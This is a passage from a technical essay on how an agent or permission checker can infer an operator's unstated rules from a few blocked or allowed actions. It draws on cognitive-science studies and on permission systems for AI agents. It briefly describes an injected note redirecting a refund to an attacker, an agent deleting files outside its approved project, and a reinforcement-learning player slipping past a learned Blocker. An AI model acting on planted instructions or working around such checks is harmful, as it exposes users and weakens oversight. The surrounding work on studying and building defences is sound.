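The agent has to supply the prior, and the answer is sensitive to it. With a prior of 0.01 for L and 0.2475 for each of the others, L becomes the most probable at 56% and C falls to 37%. The chance that the operator would forbid a new route for customer data drops from 89% to 44%. L overtakes C once L's prior passes about 0.0067, and with five equal priors its posterior would be 97%.

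A prior of 0.001 is reasonable for L because L is only one of the 120 possible lists of three from the ten kinds of customer-data export. Giving each list 0.001 would amount to a 12% chance that the operator means some bare list of three exports. The agent couldn't give each one 0.01, because the total would be 120%. To give L a prior that high, the agent would need a reason to single out these three exports, such as a record of past incidents involving exactly these three.

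The likelihood formula (1/K)ⁿ also assumes that the operator can block the same kind of action twice. If operators never repeat themselves, the likelihood of three examples is 1/(3 × 2 × 1), or 1/6, under L and 1/(10 × 9 × 8), or 1/720, under C. With the original priors, the posterior probabilities are then 29% for L and 61% for C.

Treating all possible rules alike to avoid choosing a prior doesn't help either. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every subset has the same prior, the best hypothesis is always the one that contains only the examples. A learner that averages over all 2⁹⁷ office rules, rather than picking the best one, does no better. It gives every unlisted action about a 49% chance of being forbidden, close to the 50% it would give without the size principle. The size principle is useful only when the prior has narrowed the possibilities to a modest number of sensible rules.

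### People and suspicious coincidences

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether adults reason this way. They told 22 students that a puppet called Mr. Frog spoke a different language and wanted help picking out objects. The students saw either one or three pictures labelled with a made-up word such as "fep", then chose the other feps from a set of 24 objects. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles. The results below are averages across all three categories, with the dog pictures used as an example.

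| Examples shown | Very close matches (other Dalmatians) | Same everyday category (other dogs) | Same broad category (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 95% | 16% | 1% |

The second and third Dalmatians don't rule out any meaning that the first one left open, since every Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal. Yet the students picked other dogs far less often after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. When the three examples were different kinds of dog, the students picked other dogs 91% of the time. The size principle predicts this pattern, and a learner that only eliminates contradicted hypotheses could not produce it.

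The evidence that people adjust to how someone chose the examples is weaker. Xu and Tenenbaum found that learners generalised more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher presented the examples than when a source without that knowledge did. Lewis and Frank tried to replicate this in five experiments, four of them online, and overall found a smaller effect in the same direction. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) studied how far people extend a property from some things to others. People obeyed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but they did not follow it consistently. An operator reviewing an agent's interpretation of three blocks may well disagree with the agent about how much the blocks prove.

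### Weak sampling

The usual alternative to strong sampling is weak sampling, in which actions come up for reasons unrelated to the rule and the operator then labels them. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, explain the difference with someone who has the concept "cat" in mind. Under strong sampling, the person picks a random cat and calls it a cat, whereas under weak sampling they pick a random object in the room, perhaps a desk, and say whether it is a cat.

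Suppose an auditor draws three of the office's 100 kinds of action at random and asks the operator about each. They happen to be the three exports, and the operator says all three are forbidden. The auditor was equally likely to draw these three whatever the operator's rule, so every rule that contains them has the same likelihood and the posterior equals the prior. L stays at 0.1% and the others at about 25% each. The chance that the operator would forbid the brochure is then 50%, compared with 5% under strong sampling with the same three examples.

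A learner might suspect that each example has an even chance of being a random forbidden action or a random action that turned out to be forbidden. The likelihood of one example under a rule of size K is then ½ × 1/K + ½ × 1/100. For the office, this gives C 72%, D 12%, L 9%, F 7% and O 1%, much the same as pure strong sampling. Even if only one example in ten comes from strong sampling, C is still the most probable rule at 51%, though the chance for the brochure rises to 26%. Some doubt about sampling therefore changes the inference little, as long as the doubt is about random contamination and not a systematic gap in what the operator sees.

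### An operator who sets out to teach

Strong and weak sampling both leave the choice of examples to chance. Someone writing instructions for an agent would choose them more carefully. Shafto and colleagues call this pedagogical sampling, and they model it with two equations. The teacher picks examples d that will lead the learner to the right rule h:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The learner, knowing this, updates on what such a teacher would have picked:

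P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours helpful examples. At zero, the teacher picks at random among true examples, and as α grows, the teacher comes closer to using only the most helpful ones. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1. Each equation depends on the other's result, so they start from random sampling and calculate each in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

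They tested the model on a game in which a teacher marks points on a board to show a learner where a hidden rectangle lies. If the learner expects the two points to be at opposite corners, the best guess is the tightest rectangle around them, and if the teacher expects that guess, opposite corners are the best points to mark. Of the 73 undergraduates who took part, 18 played the teacher. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they marked inside the rectangle were in its corners. They could also mark points outside the rectangle, and 97% of those were in the band nearest the boundary. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with those points in the corners more often than chance would predict.

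Starting from strong sampling with α at 1 and the original priors, the same recursion on the five office rules converges to about 85% for C, 15% for L, and zero for D, F and O. A helpful operator who meant one of those last three rules would have included its telltale among the examples, such as a brochure for F. An agent that believes the operator is teaching therefore treats a missing telltale as nearly conclusive evidence against the rule.

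An agent that went further and assumed the operator was perfectly helpful would reach an odd conclusion, that the operator meant to forbid only the three blocked actions. A perfectly helpful operator who meant C would always include an export outside L. This happens because the class contains just one bare list. If it contained one for every set of three exports, any three blocked exports would match one of the lists, and the operator would have to block more than three to show that they meant C.

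The rectangle game suggests how an operator could teach C more efficiently. The students marked points just outside the boundary because these exclude larger rectangles. In the office, the operator can rule out D, F and O by allowing brochures and internal analysis, and L by adding one more blocked export that uses any route not yet on the list. These three statements leave only C, whereas the size principle alone gives it a probability of 74%.

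### An operator who blocks what comes up

Most operators block an action because they object to something the agent has proposed or already done, not because they are trying to teach it. What the resulting list of blocked actions reveals depends on what the person who objected could see.

The first case is an operator who reviews every proposal. The actions this operator allows are also evidence, and better evidence than the size of a rule. In the week when the agent proposed 120 brochure mailings, the operator would have blocked the first one if the rule were F or O. If the agent knows that all 120 went through after a real review, it can discard both rules. This is weak sampling with both blocked and allowed examples, so the size principle plays no role.

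If the agent has only the list of blocks and no record of approvals, strong sampling is a fair description, because each block comes from the forbidden actions among the agent's proposals. The size of a rule should then be its share of those proposals, not the number of kinds it covers. C covered 10 of the week's proposals and F covered 130, so three blocks, all customer-data exports, favour C over F by 13³, or 2,197 to 1. Counting kinds gives only 2.5³, or about 16 to 1.

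Neither calculation is right if the operator sees a biased selection of actions. Suppose the company has a tool that sends an alert whenever customer data leaves, and the operator looks only at these alerts. The operator never sees brochures or meeting confirmations, so their absence from the list is no evidence of whether they are forbidden. Among the actions the operator does see, C, D, F and O all cover the same ten kinds, so they have the same likelihood. The posterior is about 24% for each of them and 4% for L, which leaves a 48% chance that the brochure is forbidden. An agent that applied the ordinary size principle would put that chance at 5% and send the brochure with unwarranted confidence.

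The blocks may not be independent either. If the operator added all three in one afternoon in response to a single leak, they are closer to one example than to three. With n = 1, C's posterior is only 47%, with D at 24%, F at 19%, O at 9% and L under 1%.

So no single sampling assumption suits operators in general, and the list of blocked actions doesn't show which one applies. A log of why each action came to the operator's attention, and what else the operator reviewed at the time, would help considerably. Without it, an agent has reason to trust the exclusion of L less than the calculation suggests if the blocks look like reactions to specific incidents, and to trust the exclusion of F and O less if the operator seems to have been watching only customer data.

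### Defaults for unlisted actions

People who learn rules from other people face the same gap, since nobody can list every action. They may fill it with one of two defaults, which psychologists call "closure principles" (unrelated to the closure of a set of examples in learning theory). Natural liberty allows whatever is not forbidden, and residual prohibition forbids whatever is not allowed.

In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) used pedagogical sampling to predict that the kind of rule people hear would determine the default they infer for actions the rules don't mention. Forbidding two things is pointless if everything else is also forbidden, so a teacher who states prohibitions is probably working with natural liberty. Stating permissions is pointless if everything is already allowed. Across several experiments, people inferred natural liberty from prohibitions and residual prohibition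 from permissions. When the rules included one of each, people still tended to infer natural liberty.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, replicated the main result with 80 adults recruited online. The participants read about a farm with four barns, where older mice teach the others the Rules of Mice. Half learned that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn, and the other half learned that mice are allowed to visit those two barns. All participants then rated, from 1 to 6, whether a mouse called Marky may visit the green barn.

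| Two rules that participants read | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mice must not visit the red or yellow barn | 5.74 | 1.52 |
| Mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns | 1.93 | 5.02 |

These are large differences, but the story makes the inference easier than it would be for an agent. In the story, the book of rules "has only two rules", so a participant who takes that literally knows that no rule forbids the green barn. An office operator who has blocked three actions has not said that the list is complete, and may add to it later.

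The experiment also leaves out the problem of interpreting the rules. The mouse rules name whole barns, and the green barn doesn't particularly resemble the red and yellow ones, whereas the office agent sees three particular actions that are obviously alike. Natural liberty, the view that the agent may do whatever the operator's rule doesn't forbid, is compatible with both L and C. It supports mailing the brochure under either rule, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may export customer data in a fourth way, because the dispute there is about whether the rule already covers it.

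Nichols and Gaus found that participants were less inclined to infer that an unlisted action was allowed when it was potentially harmful. If operators think the same way, they will expect an agent to be more hesitant to infer permission from silence about a new route for customer data than from silence about booking a meeting room. An agent could allow for this by giving L a lower prior when the blocked actions are harmful and the unlisted ones would do similar harm.

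Stegall and colleagues gave 40 other adults two obligations: mice must visit the red barn and the yellow barn. The average rating for whether Marky may visit the green barn was 4.02, not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5. The standard deviation was 2.27, close to the maximum possible for that average on a six-point scale, so many participants must have answered near one end or the other. An agent faces the same uncertainty when its user has told it to do two things and has not mentioned a third.

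Children resolved the uncertainty more strictly than adults did. Stegall and colleagues told 103 children aged four to six a simpler version of the story, using "okay", "not okay" and "have to" in place of the adult terms. After hearing that two barns were not okay, 25 of 35 children said that the green barn was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. After hearing that two barns were okay, 23 of 34 said that the green one was not, which fell just short of statistical significance. After hearing that mice have to go into two barns, 23 of 33 said that the green barn was not okay, whereas adults leaned slightly the other way. The researchers had planned for 120 children and were still collecting data.

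They suggest that young children tend to enforce norms strictly and to confuse what one ought to do with what one can do. They also suggest that the American adults may have been the unusual ones, because their culture values individual choice, and that adults in societies with tighter norms might answer more like the children. If so, an agent used in many countries can't simply take its default from American adults.

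Which default people infer is a separate question from which one serves them better. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *MORAL LEARNING in the OPEN SOCIETY*, argue that natural liberty has a striking advantage in open, changing societies because it lets people explore new circumstances without waiting for permission. An agent under residual prohibition would have to stop at every new kind of task until the operator approved it. The argument is less persuasive for actions the operator can't reverse, because it may be impossible to correct mistakes after exploring.

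### Acts, omissions and more complicated rules

A prohibition can cover only what a person does, or also what the person lets happen. May gives the example of a rule about promises, which people usually take to forbid breaking one's own promises, not to require preventing others from breaking theirs. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that the size principle explains how children could arrive at such narrow readings from scant and ambiguous evidence. A child's own breaches are a small part of all breaches, so if adults object only to things the child has done, the narrow rule predicts those objections better than the wide one.

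Suppose a wide version of C covered 20 kinds of behaviour, ten in which the agent sends out customer data and ten in which it lets the data leak, such as by noticing that a colleague's customer spreadsheet is public and leaving it there. Three blocks, all for things the agent did itself, would favour the narrow version by 2³, or 8 to 1. But an operator who reviews only the agent's actions can't block an omission. Every block would then be for an action under either version, so the 8 to 1 advantage disappears, as it did for brochures when the operator saw only customer-data alerts.

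People seem to start with a preference for narrow rules. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) describes earlier work in which a single violation, where someone deliberately caused an outcome, was enough for participants to infer that the rule forbade only causing it. Under the size principle, one example shifts the odds only a little unless the wide rule covers many more cases than the narrow one, so participants must also have had a strong prior for the narrow rule. Ayars and Nichols asked whether people could have learned that prior.

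In Ayars and Nichols's first study, participants learned three rules that forbade allowing an outcome, or three that forbade only producing it, and then had to work out a new rule. Those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In the second study, three such rules had more influence than one. In the third, participants who saw examples of laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents than those who saw laws that apply only to deliberate acts. Ayars and Nichols conclude that people form overhypotheses, which are general beliefs about what rules tend to be like, and that most people expect narrow rules because they have met so many.

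An overhypothesis could give the office agent a better prior than an invented one. If the company's earlier rules for other systems all concerned files leaving the building, F should have more weight than D before the operator blocks anything. If the operator has twice blocked one action and later turned out to mind only that action, 0.001 is too low for L.

The rules in these experiments are much simpler than the legal and moral rules that adults know, which include exceptions for self-defence and duress, and standards such as negligence that require comparing what someone did with what else they could have done. Showing that statistical learning could produce a preference for narrow rules doesn't show that it could produce these more complex rules, or that children learn this way. The accounts also start with a learner who already has concepts such as causing, allowing and intending, and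 a set of candidate rules expressed in them. May adds that parents rarely spell out the exceptions to rules like the one against lying. He thinks children pick up many of these exceptions from how people react, and that adults also revise their rules when they notice an inconsistency, which is a different process from counting examples.

The office agent has to deal with exceptions as well, and the size principle gives it almost no help in detecting them. Suppose the operator means C but would allow one of its ten kinds of action, sending payment records to the company's bank. That rule covers nine kinds, so three examples favour it over C by (10/9)³, or 1.4 to 1. Thirty blocked exports, none of them to the bank, would favour it by about 24 to 1. Three examples are enough to make a rule covering 50 kinds of action look doubtful next to one covering ten, but the agent's conclusion about whether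 the bank is an exception would still depend almost entirely on its prior.

### Two ways lawyers read a list

Courts have long used maxims called canons of construction to interpret lists of examples. Two of them support opposite conclusions for the office. *Ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", applies when general words follow a list of specific things. If a lease bans "cats, dogs, rabbits and other animals", a court may read "other animals" as other pets, which would rule out a hamster but allow bees in the garden. *Expressio unius est exclusio alterius* means that mentioning one thing excludes others. If the lease bans only "cats, dogs and rabbits", the tenant can argue that hamsters are allowed.

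The first canon treats the three blocked exports as examples of a kind, which suggests C, while the second treats them as the complete list, which is L. The wording determines which canon is available, because *ejusdem generis* needs a general phrase to interpret, and a bare list of blocked actions has none. An operator who adds "and anything similar" supplies one, but the agent would still have to decide what counts as similar, since all three exports are also company files and things sent outside.

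*Expressio unius*, the inference that a list of bans permits whatever it leaves out, is reasonable when the drafter considered the full range of possibilities and left some out on purpose, but weak when the drafter never thought of them. A landlord deciding which pets to ban probably considered hamsters, but an operator who blocked three exports on the days they happened may never have considered a fourth.

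## Describing an action by its wording, its effect or its consequence

The calculations so far took the office's 100 kinds of action as given, already sorted by what they contain and where they go. A permission checker has to do that sorting itself. When the agent tries to email a customer list to an outside address, the checker receives a tool call such as

`send_email(to="buyer@partner.example", attachment="sales/customers.xlsx")`

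and the terms in which it records this call determine which other actions can count as similar.

The checker can record an action's wording. A rule then keeps part of the text and replaces the rest with a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything. Examples are "any email to this address" and "any email with an attachment". Neither covers posting the same spreadsheet at a public link, because that call starts with a different tool name. No choice of wildcards produces C, the rule against customer data leaving the company.

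Another way is to record the effect, or what changes in the system. Here a file of customer data passes from a company machine to an outside one. The other two blocked actions have the same effect, so the natural rule is C. Leaving out the destination gives D, leaving out the customers gives F, and leaving out the file as well gives O.

A consequence is what a person would recognise and care about, in this case that someone outside the company can read customers' private details. It usually, but not always, accompanies the effect. If the agent changes a setting so that outsiders can open a folder of customer files, the consequence is the same even though no file has moved. If the agent sends an encrypted backup to a storage company, every customer file leaves, but nobody there can read them. An operator might well forbid the settings change and allow the backup, and a checker that looked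 only for files leaving the company would get both wrong.

Wording is the easiest of the three to check, and denylists for agents that run typed commands rely on it. But *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 real denylists and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block the operations they targeted.

### The least general description

Once we fix the language of descriptions, we generalise by moving to a description that covers more actions. The descriptions form a partial order, in which one description lies below another if the other covers all the actions it covers. C lies below both D and F, but neither D nor F lies below the other. A partial order is a lattice if any two descriptions have a smallest description that covers both and a largest one that both cover. The five office rules become a lattice if we add "every action" at the top.

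A cautious learner with two blocked actions chooses the narrowest description that covers both, which logicians call their least general generalisation. *Anti-unification and Generalization* (Cerna and Kutsia, 2023) traces the idea to work by Plotkin and by Reynolds in 1970. For plain symbolic expressions, the procedure compares the two part by part, keeps what matches, and puts a variable where they differ. From email(customers, Ann) and email(customers, Bob) it produces email(customers, X), which means emailing the customers file to anyone. email(Y, X) would also cover both examples, but it includes emailing other files.

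If the same mismatch occurs twice, the procedure uses the same variable both times, which preserves the relationship between the two places. For example, if the operator blocks sending Acme's invoice to Acme and Birch's invoice to Birch, the procedure produces "sending X's invoice to X", which does not cover sending Acme's invoice to Birch.

Two plain expressions always have exactly one least general generalisation, apart from the names of the variables, but it may be too broad to be useful. The calls email(customers, Ann) and post(customers, public link) have different outermost terms, so the procedure replaces the whole expression with X, which matches any action. An office agent that generalised from tool calls this way would stop working after the second blocked example. If it described the same two actions by their effect, it would arrive at C.

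A better vocabulary doesn't always prevent such jumps. Suppose the operator blocks an internal analysis of customer data and a brochure mailing. Only the description "every action" covers both, so the learner forbids all 100 kinds of action, though D and F together forbid just 35. It could keep two separate rules instead, but a learner that can start a new rule for any blocked action never has to generalise, and can end up with L, the bare list of blocked actions.

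Richer languages can have several least general generalisations. Suppose the order of attachments doesn't matter, and the operator blocks one email with two files from Sales and one from Legal, then another with one from Sales and two from Legal. Both emails fit "one file from Sales, one from Legal and one from anywhere" and "two files from one department and one from any department", and neither description contains the other. The closure learner would block only the overlap between them, which is the two combinations it has already seen. Cerna and Kutsia list other languages in which there are infinitely many such generalisations, or no suitable set of them.

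The language may also lack any description of what the operator meant. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) proposed a way to detect this. If no description covers all the positive examples and excludes all the negative ones, and the labels are correct, the language is inadequate. In the paper's example, a program is learning when an integration method works. The method works for cos⁵x and cos⁷x but not for an even power, and the language has a term for integers but none for odd integers. The program could add "5 or 7" as a new term, but tracing back through the solution to find why the method worked leads to a better one, "odd integer".

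The test needs negative examples, meaning actions the operator allows. If the operator only blocks actions and the language contains the description "every action", the test will never trigger, because that description fits any list of blocked actions.

### How ConLeash climbs the lattice

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a permission checker that goes up a lattice in small steps and lets the user choose how far. It works with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. ConLeash mostly generalises from approvals rather than blocks, so the two errors are reversed, and reading an approval too broadly lets through things the user never agreed to.

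When the agent makes a call, a language model reads the tool's specification and the details of the call, and describes the call in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values | Emailing the customer list |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data comes from | one exact file, its folder, any local file, the agent's own context, the internal network, the public internet | local files |
| Where it goes | the same | the public internet |
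| Sensitivity | tainted (sensitive) or untainted | tainted |
| Effects | read, write, delete, execute, start another process | write |

The user marks certain locations as sensitive, and whatever the agent makes from sensitive data inherits the label. A screenshot of a customer record would therefore count as sensitive, provided ConLeash has recorded where it came from.

A logic program then compares the description with the stored rules. Write lᵢ for the source, lₒ for the destination, τ for the sensitivity and E for the set of effects. A call φ fits inside a rule φ′ if it does so in every dimension:

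φ ⊑ φ′ ⟺ (lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′) and (lₒ ⊑ lₒ′) and (τ ⊑ τ′) and (E ⊑ E′)

For locations, a specific file lies below its folder, which lies below all local files, and the internal network lies below the public internet. For sensitivity and effects, ⊑ means "is a subset of". If the user has allowed the agent to read ordinary files in a project folder, reading one of them fits the rule. Deleting it does not, because the rule permits only reading. Reading a password file in the same folder doesn't fit either, because the rule doesn't cover sensitive files.

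ConLeash finds every rule that covers the call and keeps the most specific ones. If these agree, it follows them. If they disagree, or if no rule covers the call, it asks the user, so it neither permits unlisted actions by default (natural liberty) nor forbids them by default (residual prohibition). Users can also write bans in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", which ConLeash turns into rules that no later approval can override.

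When ConLeash has to ask, it offers options at several levels of generality. For a call that reads `utils.py`, these might cover only that file, everything in its folder `lib`, or everything in the larger folder `src`. Other options raise one of the four dimensions by a step. Raising one dimension leaves the others unchanged, so approval to read a whole folder does not include approval to delete anything in it. ConLeash stores the chosen description as a rule and checks later calls against it.

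Li and colleagues also describe an ideal version, which would look for the smallest set of rules that reproduces all the user's past decisions. If the user had only ever said yes, that set would be a few rules that allow nearly everything, which would be dangerous. Leaving the choice to the user avoids this danger.

In the office, the three blocked exports can all be described as sensitive data written from local files to the public internet. A ban in these terms also covers new routes, without any step upward. It is equivalent to C if the company has marked only customer files as sensitive. If the company has also marked its unreleased designs, the ban covers those too, because everything sensitive has the same label. D and O each need several rules, because no single location includes both local files and the agent's own context.

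The containment check suits permissions better than bans. Permission to read and write correctly covers a call that only reads. A ban on writing should presumably also cover a call that writes and deletes, but by the formal definition it doesn't, because the call has an effect the ban doesn't list. If no other rule applied, ConLeash would ask the user about the call instead of blocking it.

### Results that depend on the four dimensions

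Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on a benchmark of 984 sequences containing 3,538 tool calls, based on 13 real sets of tools such as those for Gmail and Slack. A language model wrote the sequences and the researchers reviewed them. Typically, the user approves something early on and a later call goes beyond that approval. ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the calls that stayed within earlier approvals and caught 99.4% of those that didn't. Most mistakes on the harmless calls led to an unnecessary question, which is less disruptive than a block. ConLeash got every step right in 96.1% of the sequences that used one set of tools, but in only 82.6% of those that combined several, partly because the language model described similar calls inconsistently.

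The correct answers behind these excellent scores came from simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure on the same four dimensions. Each test sequence that overstepped an approval did so in exactly one dimension. The benchmark therefore counts a call that stays within all four as harmless, even if it would anger the user. It shows that the language model can usually fill in the four fields and that the logic then works as designed, but it can't test whether these are the right four fields.

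The written bans are a better test of that, because their wording isn't limited to the four dimensions. ConLeash caught 95.0% of the violating calls in sequences with one set of tools and 97.9% in the others. Li and colleagues attribute the misses to distinctions that ConLeash's vocabulary lacks. For example, one ban was "never add external attendees to calendar events", but ConLeash had no term for the difference between a company email address and an outside one. The office operator needs the same distinction to separate emailing a customer list to a colleague from emailing it to a stranger. Naming the company's domain in the ban may be enough, since ConLeash handled bans of the form "only send emails to @acme.com addresses". ConLeash also can't express time limits such as "allow for today".

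The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and found 291 calls that crossed a boundary. ConLeash detected 278 of them (95.5%), while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. Auto mode judges whether an action is dangerous in itself, so it let an agent with approval to work in one project delete a folder in another. The comparison again defines a crossing by ConLeash's own dimensions, so some developers may not have minded some of the 285 calls that auto mode let through.

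In a study, 16 participants used ConLeash for some tasks and an ordinary prompt for others. The ordinary prompt offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow" for a whole tool. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. All 16 sided with ConLeash when told of a case where a language model would approve an action and ConLeash would ask. Participants also wrote 48 bans, of which ConLeash correctly enforced 45. The other three were vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

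People seem to like choosing among levels of generality, at least in a one-hour session, and the lasting permissions they gave were narrower than permission for a whole tool. But these results don't show how often the level they chose matched what they would have wanted for later calls, and the two error rates depend on that match.

### Other choices of dimensions

ConLeash's dimensions leave out some of users' concerns. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. ConLeash records deletion as an effect, but not whether a backup exists.

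*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes each call by its relation to the user's request. A language model judges whether the user wants an action at all, how clear the request is, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the user's goal, and whether the request justifies the details of the call. A fixed policy then allows or denies the call. Suppose Alice asks for a $1,500 refund to Bob, but a note planted by an attacker tells the agent to pay Eve instead. Both payments would use the same tool for the same amount, but Alice's request justifies only Bob as the recipient, so the policy denies the payment to Eve.

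The five attributes have 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2 possible values, so every conceivable action must fit one of 96 descriptions. Suppose an employee asks the office agent to email a customer list to a partner. The request is clear and calls for an action, the action is risky, the tool serves the goal and the details match. Alice's refund to Bob has the same five values, so a policy that stopped the customer list would also stop the refund. Ma and colleagues expect such cases and have the designer add an attribute when the existing ones can't express a requirement. Utgoff and Mitchell wanted to automate this kind of repair.

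Each application can also supply its own vocabulary. In *AC4A* (2026), a calendar program defines its own types of resource and action, so a user can grant access to the calendar for July. This gives finer terms within one application, but a rule like C has to cover email, web links and file servers together. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only one lets users write a policy as an arbitrary program. Such a program could express nearly any rule, but someone has to write it.

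### Labelling tools by their consequences

Most people would rather say "don't spend my money" than specify sources and destinations. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a mapper that connects such statements to tools. A language model reads a tool's name, description and accepted inputs, then labels what the tool can do (read, delete, send, spend and so on), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment. One tool can have several action labels.

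Three people independently labelled 120 tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69% of these tools, and its main action label matched for 90%. Agreement was 78% on data sensitivity and 87% on outside effects.

Yan also compared the model with three simpler methods, this time on all 120 tools, including the 20 used for refinement:

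| Method | All action labels match | Main action matches |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Looking for action words in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Assigning a broad level (read, write or admin) | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similarly worded tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

A tool's name and description are a fair guide to its main action but a poor guide to its other actions. Those other actions matter because a rule against deleting should also cover a tool that mainly edits records but can delete them.

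Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category of action to see what the errors would do in practice. The mapper failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the blocked category and stopped 4% of those that didn't. Sending its low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share of blocked-category tools that could pass without review to 11%, but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. The mapper made many of its errors with high confidence, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. The model also gave five of ten deliberately difficult tools different action labels in different runs. Yan concludes that the mapper isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

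Even a perfect mapper of this kind would label tools rather than individual calls, so a rule based on its labels would apply equally to a refund and a theft made with the same tool.

It is also hard to set a single rule for a broad category. For a study of how 113 people use permission systems, Yan reduced the labels to four: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. In the simulated day that participants supervised, each of the first three included some actions that the task required and some that went beyond it, so neither "allow" nor "never" was right for the whole category.

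The office operator who means C would have the same trouble with these four categories. Even if every action had the right label, "never send or publish information" would cover at least O, and "never access private information" would cover roughly D. Choosing both would forbid everything that falls under either one, not just their overlap, because the strictest matching rule wins. The agent would lose 60 kinds of action, 50 of which the operator wanted to allow.

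## Learning from past allow and block decisions

A system can learn that its rule is too broad from allowed actions, but not from blocked ones. It can rule out F and O if the operator reads and allows a single brochure email, and D if the operator approves a single internal analysis of customer data.

These two approvals also make the way the operator chose the blocked examples matter less. With blocks alone, the chance that the brochure was forbidden was 5% or 48%, depending on whether the operator had looked beyond customer-data alerts. After the two approvals, both calculations give 87% for C and 13% for L. To choose between C and L, the agent needs a decision about a fourth way of exporting customer data.

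### Imitating a person who intervenes

With thousands of recorded decisions, a system can learn to predict them directly. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tried this with programs learning to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favouring those that earn points. Such a program normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, so the researchers had a person step in before the mistake happened.

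For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the player was about to do something catastrophic, the researcher substituted a safe action and the player lost points. The researchers recorded each situation, the proposed action, and whether the person had blocked it, then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict the blocks. To miss almost no catastrophic actions, they started with a threshold low enough that the Blocker stopped anything faintly suspicious, and raised it only until the player could learn the game. The Blocker then replaced the person for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

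| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | none |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | none |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Players without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on players it had not been trained with, including one that had earned points for entering the forbidden zone. Penalties without blocking were not enough, because the players kept forgetting what they had learned and retrying the catastrophic actions.

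An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner. The player had discovered that dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the player learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to recognize the danger because that position looked unlike the others, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. An office checker trained on past decisions has the same weakness if the agent responds to each block by trying something else. Eventually the agent will propose a screenshot, and the checker may never have seen one.

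The method also needs a lot of human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

time = time per decision × actions reviewed per forbidden action × forbidden examples needed

Collecting 120 examples in Pong took 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Collecting them takes longer when the agent already behaves well. Once the Pong player had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it approached the zone only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. The office agent that attempted 10 exports among 210 actions in a week would supply 120 examples in 12 weeks, and the operator would have to review 2,520 actions. If it attempted only one export a week, this would take more than two years.

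Later methods made more use of each intervention. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) combined interventions with demonstrations of the whole task. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that penalizes the agent when a person takes over and another that stores the person's corrections as training examples. Its own system trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a person as a backstop.

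### Inferring rules from what a competent person avoids

When nobody has blocked anything, the rules can sometimes be inferred from a record of someone who knows them doing the job. If that person keeps passing up an easy and profitable course of action, a rule probably forbids it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning turns this reasoning into an algorithm. Later work builds on the formulation in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019).

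Their method assumes that we know how rewarding each course of action is apart from any rule. Let ξ be a complete sequence of steps and R(ξ) its reward. A person whose choices are good but not perfect, and who obeys a rule h, chooses ξ with probability

P(ξ | h) = e^R(ξ) ÷ Z(h) if h allows ξ, and 0 otherwise

Z(h) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all the sequences that h allows. For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of these probabilities:

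P(ξ₁, …, ξ_N | h) = e^(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) ÷ Z(h)^N

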